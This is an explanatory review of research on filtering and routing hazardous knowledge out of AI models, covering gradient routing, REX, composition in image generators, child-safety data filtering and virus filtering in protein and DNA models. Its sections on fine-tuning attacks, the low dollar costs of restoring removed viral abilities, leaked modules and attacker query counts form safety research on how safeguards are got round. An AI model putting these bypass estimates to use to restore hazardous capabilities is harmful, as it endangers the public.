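A developer may want to control several hazardous subjects separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module for each subject to every layer, next to a large core. For example, the virology module always learns from virology text, while the core learns from only a random share of it. On some batches of general text, training switches on a random module, so that the core learns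 to work with or without one. The developer can later remove any combination of modules, so four modules give 16 possible versions of the model.

Letting the core learn from more of the hazardous text improves its performance on kept topics but also leaves it with more of the unwanted knowledge. Roland and colleagues measure both effects with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss as the core. In small models trained on children's stories, letting the core learn from all the text on special topics instead of none raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on kept topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. Even 0.69 is high, because all the stories use the same simple language.

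For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM run gave about the same results as five separately filtered models, although the core had learned from half of the batches on the four special subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods left relatively less knowledge of the removed subjects in larger models. However, the researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. They also changed how GRAM combined gradients at 5 billion parameters, and this change made GRAM look unusually good at the virology it was meant to keep.

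Fine-tuning restored the topics removed by GRAM about as slowly as it did after filtering. In the children's-story models, it raised the compute ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt, an unlearning method. The fine-tuning attack on the larger models used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. A longer attack might expose knowledge that the core learned from its share of the hazardous text.

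GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data for a 400-million-parameter model and let unlabelled text update the core and every module. With all the modules removed, the compute ratio on the four special subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained after filtering with the same labels. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

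*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses gradient routing on larger models for a different purpose, to remove unwanted behaviour. It applies the method to add-on weights for already trained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These removal methods need a new training run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to apply the idea to existing models. The method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight per token.

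REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does. It copies eight of them in each layer and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies and the router, while general text changes the original experts and the router, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms push the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere. Jin and colleagues then delete the copies and apply RMU to the remaining experts.

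The table shows Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The last column gives its accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU clean-up alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | not reported |
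| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, but fine-tuned with the copies back in place and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the copies lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and RMU lowered it by another 30. In the other two models, deletion alone left accuracy on the biology test at 64% and 70%. Much of the hazardous knowledge therefore remained in the original experts or in layers that the method doesn't move.

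Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result, which matters for a developer who wants to fine-tune the model before releasing it. The copies absorb most of the hazardous learning during fine-tuning, and deleting them afterwards removes it. But someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have the copies, so 63.0% is the better guide to what happens after release. That is well below the 78.8% for RMU alone, but this fine-tuning wasn't aimed at restoring biology knowledge. REX did better on the cybersecurity test, where directly fine-tuning the reduced models brought their accuracy to only about 36%, compared with 51% to 59% for the original models after the same fine-tuning.

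REX also removed a lot of legitimate biology knowledge. Qwen3.5's average score on ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its average on other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

### Two models from one training run

Because the forget part holds the removed knowledge, one training run can produce both a full model and a reduced one. A company could give the full model to vetted virologists and the reduced one to everyone else. With filtering, it would have to train each version separately. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, considers that prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

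Even before anything is deleted, the full model is not always good enough to be worth having. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the settings that removed the most biology also made the full model poor at biology. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computation. Looser masking lowered that figure to 30%, but the model then kept more biology after deletion than a model trained on filtered data. GRAM handles this trade-off better, since its models stayed close to ordinary ones on the subjects they kept.

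A company can also produce two versions without a second full training run by training one model on filtered data and then training a small add-on for each hazardous subject. In Roland and colleagues' tests, this approach matched GRAM for the same total computation when all the labels were correct. It also keeps all labelled hazardous text out of the main model's training data. GRAM did better when users needed several subjects at once or when half the labels were missing.

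With either approach, a developer who keeps the removed part has to guard it. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into their reduced Qwen3.5, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training. A GRAM module for the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If such a file leaked, anyone with the matching open-weight model could restore the removed knowledge with almost no work. A developer who only wants to release a reduced model can avoid this risk by destroying the removed part.

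The developer also has to choose the subjects before training. If a new hazard emerges afterward, no module will contain it, and the developer will need unlearning or a method like REX. If the developer needs only one reduced model and has good labels, filtering is simpler, reduces general ability less and resists fine-tuning about as well. Gradient routing is more attractive when labels miss much of the forget domain or when some users need the full model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

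## Can a model assemble omitted content from what remains?

Filtering, suppression and gradient routing all act on training examples that contain the forget domain, but a model may not need such examples to produce the unwanted content. If it has learned to draw lizards and to colour things blue, it may be able to draw a blue lizard without ever having seen one. Researchers call this composition, and it is a problem for any forget domain made of parts that are acceptable on their own.

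Image generators often combine concepts they learned separately, but it is hard to predict which combinations will work. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but failed with pandas, changing the lighting or the background instead. They suspect that the model had never seen pandas in other colours. This is hard to check among billions of web images, so the clearest evidence comes from small models trained on data that the researchers made themselves.

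### Learning the parts separately

Okawa and colleagues generated pictures of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on four of them: large red circles, and the three combinations that differ from a large red circle in only one way. The model also learned to draw the other four. It began to correctly draw the combinations that differ in two ways around the 20th pass through the data, and small blue triangles, which differ in all three, around the 40th.

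That last ability appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this by noting that a picture is correct only if every attribute is correct, so the probabilities of getting each one right multiply. If a model gets each of three attributes right half the time, independently of the others, only 12.5% of its pictures are fully correct. At 90% per attribute, 73% are. A developer who tests a weak model for a forbidden combination may therefore find almost nothing, while a somewhat better model trained on the same data may produce it regularly.

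The researchers also varied how many examples of a concept the model saw. It learned to change colour from about ten pictures of large blue circles but needed more to learn to change shape, and in each case it made little progress below a threshold. They suggest that a filter need not be perfect if it keeps a harmful concept below its threshold. But the threshold differed even between two attributes of the same toy pictures, so a developer would have trouble guessing it for a real concept.

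Whether a model can compose two concepts depends on which other combinations its training data contains. When the only small objects in the data were triangles, one model drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles, and fine-tuning did not cleanly separate size from shape.

### Variety matters more than quantity

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models on simple synthetic pictures, withheld some pairings of two attributes, and then asked the models for those pairings. Each value, such as "blue" or "triangle", appeared in at least one training pairing. The table shows how often the models got one of the two attributes right on the withheld pairings.

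| Pair of attributes | Attribute scored | Trained on 25% of pairings | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

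Shape and count was the only pair where neither attribute improved with variety. Most of those pictures contained objects that touched, and the scoring program treated touching objects as a single object.

Training on more pairings raised accuracy when the total number of images was held fixed, even though the models saw fewer examples of each pairing. Adding examples of the same pairings did not consistently raise it. In another test, with colours and shapes, accuracy on unseen pairings was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared with six or more.

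This is evidence against relying on filters that remove only an unwanted combination. In a large web collection, each part of the combination also appears with hundreds of other things, and composition worked best under those conditions.

Removing one of the parts looks more promising, because the models rarely went far beyond the range of their data. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they could usually draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Sethi and colleagues also found that larger training sets did not extend the range of sizes the models could draw. But these were simple shapes on a small canvas, and concepts in real photographs don't have such clear boundaries.

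### Filtering out one part

Developers worry most about composition when it could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content might combine the two without having seen any CSAM. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore recommend removing children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering out children would work. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the unwanted combination.

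The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways for the filter to detect children, using about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The best method using only captions found 58.8% of the pictures with children, and the best using only images found 87.9%. Combining captions and images raised this to 93.9%, but the combined detector also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children. Because only about a sixth of the pictures included children, nearly two-thirds of those it flagged showed no children.

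Creţu and colleagues used this detector to filter all of CC3M, which has 2.3 million images, and LAION-Face, which has 34 million pictures with human faces. It removed about 27% of each. They estimate that 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, or roughly 0.6% and 2% of the images kept. A detector with a higher detection rate on LAION-Face would have cost about $23,400 and taken nearly 12,000 days if it had processed the images one at a time.

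The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections, keeping everything else the same. Raters recruited online recorded on a seven-point scale how confident they were that a generated image showed a child wearing glasses, and estimated the person's age. An image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

### From a success rate to a number of attempts

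Creţu and colleagues express a model's resistance as the number of queries an attacker needs. With r again the chance that a single attempt succeeds, this is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

where α is the chance of success that the attacker wants. The researchers set α at 0.95. Solving for n gives log(0.05) / log(1 − r), rounded up to a whole number. If r is 0.25, the formula gives 10.4, so the attacker needs 11 queries. If r is 0.01, it gives 298.1, so the attacker needs 299. For small r, the answer is close to 3 divided by r.

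The filtered CC3M model required 12 queries and the filtered LAION-Face model required 9. These counts imply that 22% to 31% of attempts still succeeded. Against a more determined attacker, the counts fell to 9 and 7. The formula treats the success rate, r, as constant, so it overstates the effort for anyone who learns from failed attempts.

Before fine-tuning, filtering lowered the raters' confidence by 2.4 points on the seven-point scale for CC3M and 2.1 for LAION-Face. After fine-tuning, the differences shrank to 0.9 and 0.4 points. The fine-tuned CC3M model needed one more query than the unfiltered model, and the fine-tuned LAION-Face model needed no more than its unfiltered counterpart.

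The people in images that counted as successes also looked older, with the average estimated age rising from about 7.5 to about 15 on both collections. Fine-tuning brought it down to 11.3 for CC3M and 9.9 for LAION-Face. The query count does not reflect this change because a person who looks 15 counts the same as one who looks 7. The detector may miss teenagers more often than young children, which would leave more teenagers in the training data, but the age estimates alone are not enough to confirm this.

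### What perfect filtering would change

These results reflect leaks as well as composition, because each filtered model could still learn about children from thousands of remaining pictures. To rule out leaks, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released after the model was trained. None of their prompts, including 20 different written descriptions, got the model to draw it.

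After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model also drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. Perfect filtering can therefore stop people who only write prompts, at least for a concept this distinctive, but it does not stop a fine-tuned model from combining the restored concept with other concepts it has learned.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a child wearing glasses is an imperfect substitute for CSAM. CSAM is more complex, so a model's ability to produce one may not match its ability to produce the other. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that keeps its model's weights private can add prompt checks and monitoring. If 12 queries are enough to get the unwanted content, the model is clearly unprotected, but a much higher count would not establish safety, since some offenders have plenty of time and may pool their computing power.

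### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Removing pictures of children also changed how the models drew things that often appear with children. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model was not. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and Creţu and colleagues suggest that filtering removed most of its playgrounds because children are the people most likely to be there. CC3M has many pictures without people, which may have included enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

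Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. The one trained on LAION-Face also more often drew mothers and women as paintings or in other non-photographic styles. In some cases, filtering made it easier to get a recognisable mother, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers contained fewer other people.

Using a detector with fewer false alarms removed some of the damage but introduced other damage. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked more stylised, but on CC3M, playgrounds became harder to produce and mothers looked more stylised. A standard measure of overall image quality changed significantly in only two of the comparisons, so a developer who checked only that measure could miss these shifts.

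Larger datasets should leave more examples of playgrounds and mothers after filtering. But Creţu and colleagues expect models' depictions of such concepts to remain skewed if the filter removes some kinds of example more often than others. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) raise the concern that gaps in training data can erase groups of people from a model's output, and that safety filters can make this worse.

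### Wider and narrower filters

A wider filter can give stronger protection. In 2021, OpenAI released a small version of its image generator GLIDE after removing pictures of people of all ages from the training data. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, adjusted their classifier to miss fewer than 1% of pictures with people. They found no people in the images it passed from a batch of 1,024. The model also produced no recognisable humans when they tried prompts designed to defeat the filter.

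The filter may still have missed many pictures of people. Finding none in a sample of about a thousand cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 pictures in every 100 million. So GLIDE's result may not have required perfect removal, which fits Okawa and colleagues' idea of a threshold. The model was also small, at 300 million parameters, and Nichol and colleagues did not measure a success rate to compare with Creţu and colleagues' figures.

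A classifier can also recognise a broad category more reliably. Telling whether a picture contains a person is easier than telling whether that person is under 18, and defining sexually explicit conduct is harder than either. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children partly because that category is less ambiguous than sexual content.

Filtering the training data left GLIDE unable to draw people, which makes it much less useful than commercial image generators. The filtered model was also worse at harmless symbols, such as an orange triangle or the recycling sign, than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to its smaller training set. The model trained on the full dataset was also much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

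The wide filter covered GLIDE's training data but not that of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. When Nichol and colleagues used a public version of CLIP to steer the filtered GLIDE's sampler, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The added risk was small, because CLIP gave images of about the same quality when paired with another public image generator. But the test shows that a second model can bring back omitted content, as can the first model's remaining knowledge.

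The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 took the narrower approach. They removed images that an automatic classifier rated very likely to be unsafe for work, and kept ordinary pictures of people. The model stayed useful for drawing people, but Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which it still produced sexually explicit images. This is consistent with the modest drop in nudity that Heng and Soh measured.

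How broadly to filter the training data depends on what the model is for. A generator of furniture or landscapes could be trained without any pictures of people and without much harm to its users. Removing them all would do more harm to users of a general-purpose generator, so its developer has to choose a narrower filter and accept that the model will still learn some of the parts that make up the omitted content.

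### Facts that no document states

A language model could recover a fact that its developer removed from every page, if several pages together still imply it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, which picked up French from quoted phrases. That case is easier to filter, because a token filter could have removed the phrases.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer such facts. They gave cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is correct, so a few documents can identify Paris without naming it.

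The training data included about 5,000 of these statements for each of five cities, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to choose between typical foods from the unknown city's country and from neighbouring countries, putting an average probability of 57% on the correct food.

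In another task, models saw only the inputs and outputs of simple functions, and could then write out the rule for many of them. This worked even for functions such as x + 883, which probably did not appear often in the original training data. Combining several inferred functions was harder, with scores only modestly above the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

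Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models were unlikely to piece together omitted content in cases that mattered for safety, because those cases would need much more complex inference. Their set-up also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of hints, whereas real hints are scattered among billions of unrelated pages. The models also already knew about Paris, so they only had to match a new label to a familiar place. A model trained on filtered data might have no familiar answer to match the label to.

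However, that conclusion is based on two models that are now old, and the more capable one was better at inference. The researchers also did not let the models reason in writing before answering. Users can normally ask a model to do this, which gives it another way to piece together facts it learned separately.

Later work suggests that models also infer general traits from narrow data. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to give 19th-century bird names started to behave as if it were living in that century. Filtering documents one at a time would not remove this training data, because a list of bird names contains nothing objectionable.

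*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the general point using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a filter catches every harmful document, the mutual information between those documents and the trained weights is zero. But the model can still learn skills useful for the harmful task from safe documents. For example, a model that has learned multiplication could still calculate 17 × 24 even if a developer had deleted every page that says 17 × 24 = 408.

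A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, because the date does not follow from anything else it knows. Filtering should therefore be better at withholding arbitrary details and the results of unpublished experiments than conclusions that follow from general principles. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had apparently not worked out much hazardous biology from the ordinary biology left in their data, but a model that reasons better could infer more from the same text.

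## Does filtering last in biological models?

Protein and DNA models are a cleaner test of data filtering than language models. Filtering text requires judging what each page is about, whereas the databases of biological sequences used to train these models record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can therefore choose the data to remove by taxonomy, such as every protein from a virus, without a blocklist or classifier.

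A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists can write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. DNA can be written with only four. A model trained on millions of these strings learns which letters tend to occur together. Researchers use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, to study its folded shape and to design new proteins. Most of the models are open-weight, and some of the same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus.

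Some developers therefore leave viruses out of their training data. In the model card for ESM3-open, a model that designs proteins, EvolutionaryScale says it removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a DNA model trained on 9.3 trillion letters from every domain of life. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly and that its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked.

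These checks show that the released model lacks some capability, but not how hard it would be to restore. They also don't show how well Evo 2 would have performed if its training data had included the viruses, because nobody has trained that version.

### Filtering viruses out of ESM-2

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compares protein models trained from scratch with and without viral data. The models use the design of an existing model, ESM-2, and come in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one on 315 billion tokens, where a token is one amino acid.

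They used four filters, each removing everything that the next one down removes and more.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

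The researchers used two narrower groups, viruses on official control lists and influenza A, only for testing. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

ESM-2 is trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of the protein. Evo 2 predicts each DNA letter from those before it, so it can generate whole sequences. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* cites this difference as a reason why models that fill in gaps pose less biosecurity risk than Evo. The ESM-2 results measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, so they may not apply to how well another model designs them.

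Maiwald and colleagues tested three abilities. The first was filling in hidden amino acids, scored with the usual loss. The second was ranking mutations by how much they affect a protein, scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. This correlation is 1 if the model and the laboratory put the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The third was predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch once it folds.

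### Where the damage falls

The table compares tier 1 models with unfiltered ones on viral proteins. A rise in loss or a fall in correlation means filtering made the model worse.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

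On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the correlation by less than 0.009. Predictions of which parts of a protein touch followed the same pattern. At 3 billion parameters, precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on the others. Few of the language-model filters described earlier harmed the retain domain so little.

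The effect on the forget domain is moderate, however. A rise of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model does. The gap widens with size, but the filtered models also improve on viruses as they grow. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the tier 1 models' by 0.071. Bigger filtered models still learn about viruses from other organisms' proteins, but more slowly than they would from viral proteins.

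This also explains why the widest filter matters more for large models. Adding the similar non-viral proteins to the filter made almost no difference at 8 million parameters. At 3 billion, viral loss rose by about 0.26 instead of 0.173. About four-fifths of what the tier 0 filter removes is not viral, yet the loss on other non-viral proteins hardly changed. Large image models can assemble omitted content from acceptable parts, and the similar non-viral proteins seem to serve as the equivalent parts here.

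Filtering does most of its damage to one viral family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the largest tier 1 model, they account for about 77.5% of the total rise in viral loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. They are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so those predictions had more room to get worse.

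A developer who looked only at average viral performance would overestimate how well filtering protects against the viruses that governments worry about most. In the 650-million-parameter model, tier 1 filtering raised the loss by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting families outside the control lists, but by only 0.070 on the listed viruses and 0.008 on influenza A. The influenza figure may understate what filtering can do, because the researchers had already removed close matches to a large set of influenza proteins from every training set, including the unfiltered one, to keep their tests fair.

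At 650 million parameters, the narrower filters (tiers 2 and 3) mostly hurt predictions for the virus families they removed and had little effect on the families they left in. The apparent exceptions were mainly families with few test sequences. A developer can therefore target a filter fairly precisely, but cannot expect removing one family to protect against another.

### Eighty dollars to undo

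The researchers next fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted an ability as recovered when it reached the level of the unfiltered model of the same size.

The table gives the computing cost for models trained with the tier 0 filter, at $4 an hour per data-centre graphics processor. The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

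| Parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The first column shows the test group, mainly viruses that infect bacteria, on which performance took longest to recover at 650 million parameters. The highest cost is close to the estimate of under $100 for reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter in a language model.

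Larger models cost more to restore after filtering, but the cost starts so low that it is still trivial at 3 billion parameters, so the safeguard is not durable. Although a larger model learns more from each fine-tuning step, filtering leaves it further behind its unfiltered counterpart, and each step takes more computation. The original training of the largest model would cost nearly $19,000 at the same prices, by the usual estimate of the operations involved. Undoing the filter costs at most about 0.4% of that.

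The trend is also less certain than it appears from the dollar figures. Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models need more data for recovery. The amount at least doubled between 150 million and 650 million parameters. But the 3-billion-parameter model requires 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million one. Dividing its cost of $47 to $79 by 4.1 gives $11 to $19, a range that includes the smaller model's cost. The increase in cost between those two sizes could therefore come entirely from the extra computation per token, with no increase in the data an attacker needs.

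Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where the fine-tuning needed for recovery shrank as a share of the original training. Part of the difference may be because all the protein models were trained on the same amount of data, whatever their size. Each protein model was also trained only once.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a filtered model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 40 billion parameters would cost roughly $600 to $1,050. Any organised group could still afford that, so computing cost alone would protect a model only if it rose much faster than model size.

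Recovery had few side effects. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than the filter had changed it but far less than the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that fine-tuning closed. The restored ability also helped with further training. After the largest models were trained on laboratory measurements, the recovered model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on unseen viral tests, while the filtered model remained 0.063 behind.

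Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone also restored part of the ability. It raised the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning stayed 0.091 ahead. A user with no interest in viruses could therefore weaken the safeguard by accident, but would not remove it.

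### Evo 2 without a control

Tests on Evo 2 suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They used it to measure how well the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 predicts viral genomes, ranks mutations in viral proteins and estimates how severe a virus is.

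To see how far relearning spreads, the researchers fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. When the held-back virus was another species in the same genus, the model learned to predict it as accurately as harmless DNA of a kind in its original training data, in less than one hour on one graphics processor. When they held back a whole genus, fine-tuning on the rest of its family was much less effective. In one family, perplexity on the held-back genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in another it did not fall significantly.

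Together with the results from the narrow ESM-2 filters, this roughly indicates how broad a filter has to be. Withholding one species does little if its close relatives remain in the training data, but data from other viruses does not readily make up for a missing genus or family. The two studies use different models and measures, however, and neither establishes a general threshold.

For mutations, fine-tuning raised Evo 2's average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, using about 29 processor-hours. That approaches the score of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model and, as Maiwald and colleagues note, is relatively weak on viral proteins, so approaching its score does not show that Evo 2 recovered everything it lost to filtering. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also improved some of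 Evo 2's viral abilities by fine-tuning, but their results do not show a full recovery either.

Wei and colleagues also claim that part of the knowledge was in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a simple linear function, to predict the effects of mutations from the model's internal activations. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159, about as good as the fine-tuned model. A probe for the severity of influenza strains reached 0.46.

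The researchers trained the probes on measurements from viruses, which improved the probes' predictions. To find out how much that helped, they fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences as such. Evo 2's probe did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on severity. Those margins imply Llama scores of about 0.10 and 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's score in each case. The rest of Evo 2's score probably reflects general knowledge of how genes and proteins work, which it could have learned from other organisms. Measuring how much the filter removed from those activations would require a comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2.

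All these correlations except the last are low. Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities are still limited and not easy to exploit for harm.

### High scores without viral training data

*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 DNA and RNA models on viral tasks. Some models had trained on many viruses and others on none. In the main tests, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's activations to identify a virus's place in the family tree or the kind of host it infects. The table shows scores out of 100 on viruses from genera absent from the classifier's training data.

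| Model | Viruses in its original training data | Family tree | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | None | 69.9 | 80.7 |
| BiLSTM, a simple network trained only for these tasks | None | 66.1 | 84.4 |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Only those that infect bacteria | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| Genos-10B | None | 18.1 | 56.5 |

AIDO.DNA-7B did nearly as well as the specialised viral model. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from viral remnants in other organisms' genomes. Some viruses insert their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect, and the host's descendants can inherit the copies. A filter that removes every sequence labelled as a virus misses these remnants, because the database labels them as part of the host.

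The suggestion is plausible, but Ye and colleagues did not test it by removing the remnants. The evidence from the protein study is mixed. Removing non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones made filtering more effective in large models. But the tier 1 filter, which left such look-alikes in the data, had its largest effect on retroviruses, the best-known source of remnants. DNA models may learn more from remnants than protein models do, since many remnants no longer produce a protein and so would not appear in a protein database.

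The BiLSTM's scores suggest a simpler explanation, that much of what these tests require can come from the labelled viruses used to train the classifiers. The BiLSTM had no original training, yet it came within four points of AIDO.DNA-7B on the family tree and beat it on hosts. A high score shows that a model's activations help to sort viruses into groups, but it doesn't show that the model could design a virus.

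Evo 2 had the best overall results in ViroBench's generation tests. But when the researchers gave it the start of a viral gene, only 1.4% of its completions for short genes and 0.05% for long genes passed basic checks for a working protein-coding sequence. These rates cover many kinds of virus, including the ones Evo 2 had trained on, so filtering cannot be the only reason they are low.

### Access to data, and the skill to use it

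The $47 to $79 covers only computing. An attacker also needs the omitted sequences and the ability to train a model on them. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing data, which they consider reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. When the sequences are public, having to obtain them does little to hinder an attacker. A model that can consult a database while it runs might not even need fine-tuning, much as a filtered language model can use facts in its prompt.

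*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new, unpublished pathogen data into five levels. The great majority of biological data would stay open. The highest level would cover data that could teach a model how to make potentially pandemic viruses more dangerous, and only approved researchers could work with it, inside secure computing systems. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

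The ESM-2 results give one reason to favour data controls. If models need data from a particular virus family to predict that family well, controlling the data should keep the ability scarce. Controls would also make filtering last longer in an open-weight model, because users could not easily obtain the data its developer left out. But controls can do little about sequences that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their highest levels concentrate on measurements of what viruses do, while some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise well enough from sequences, the levels would need revision.

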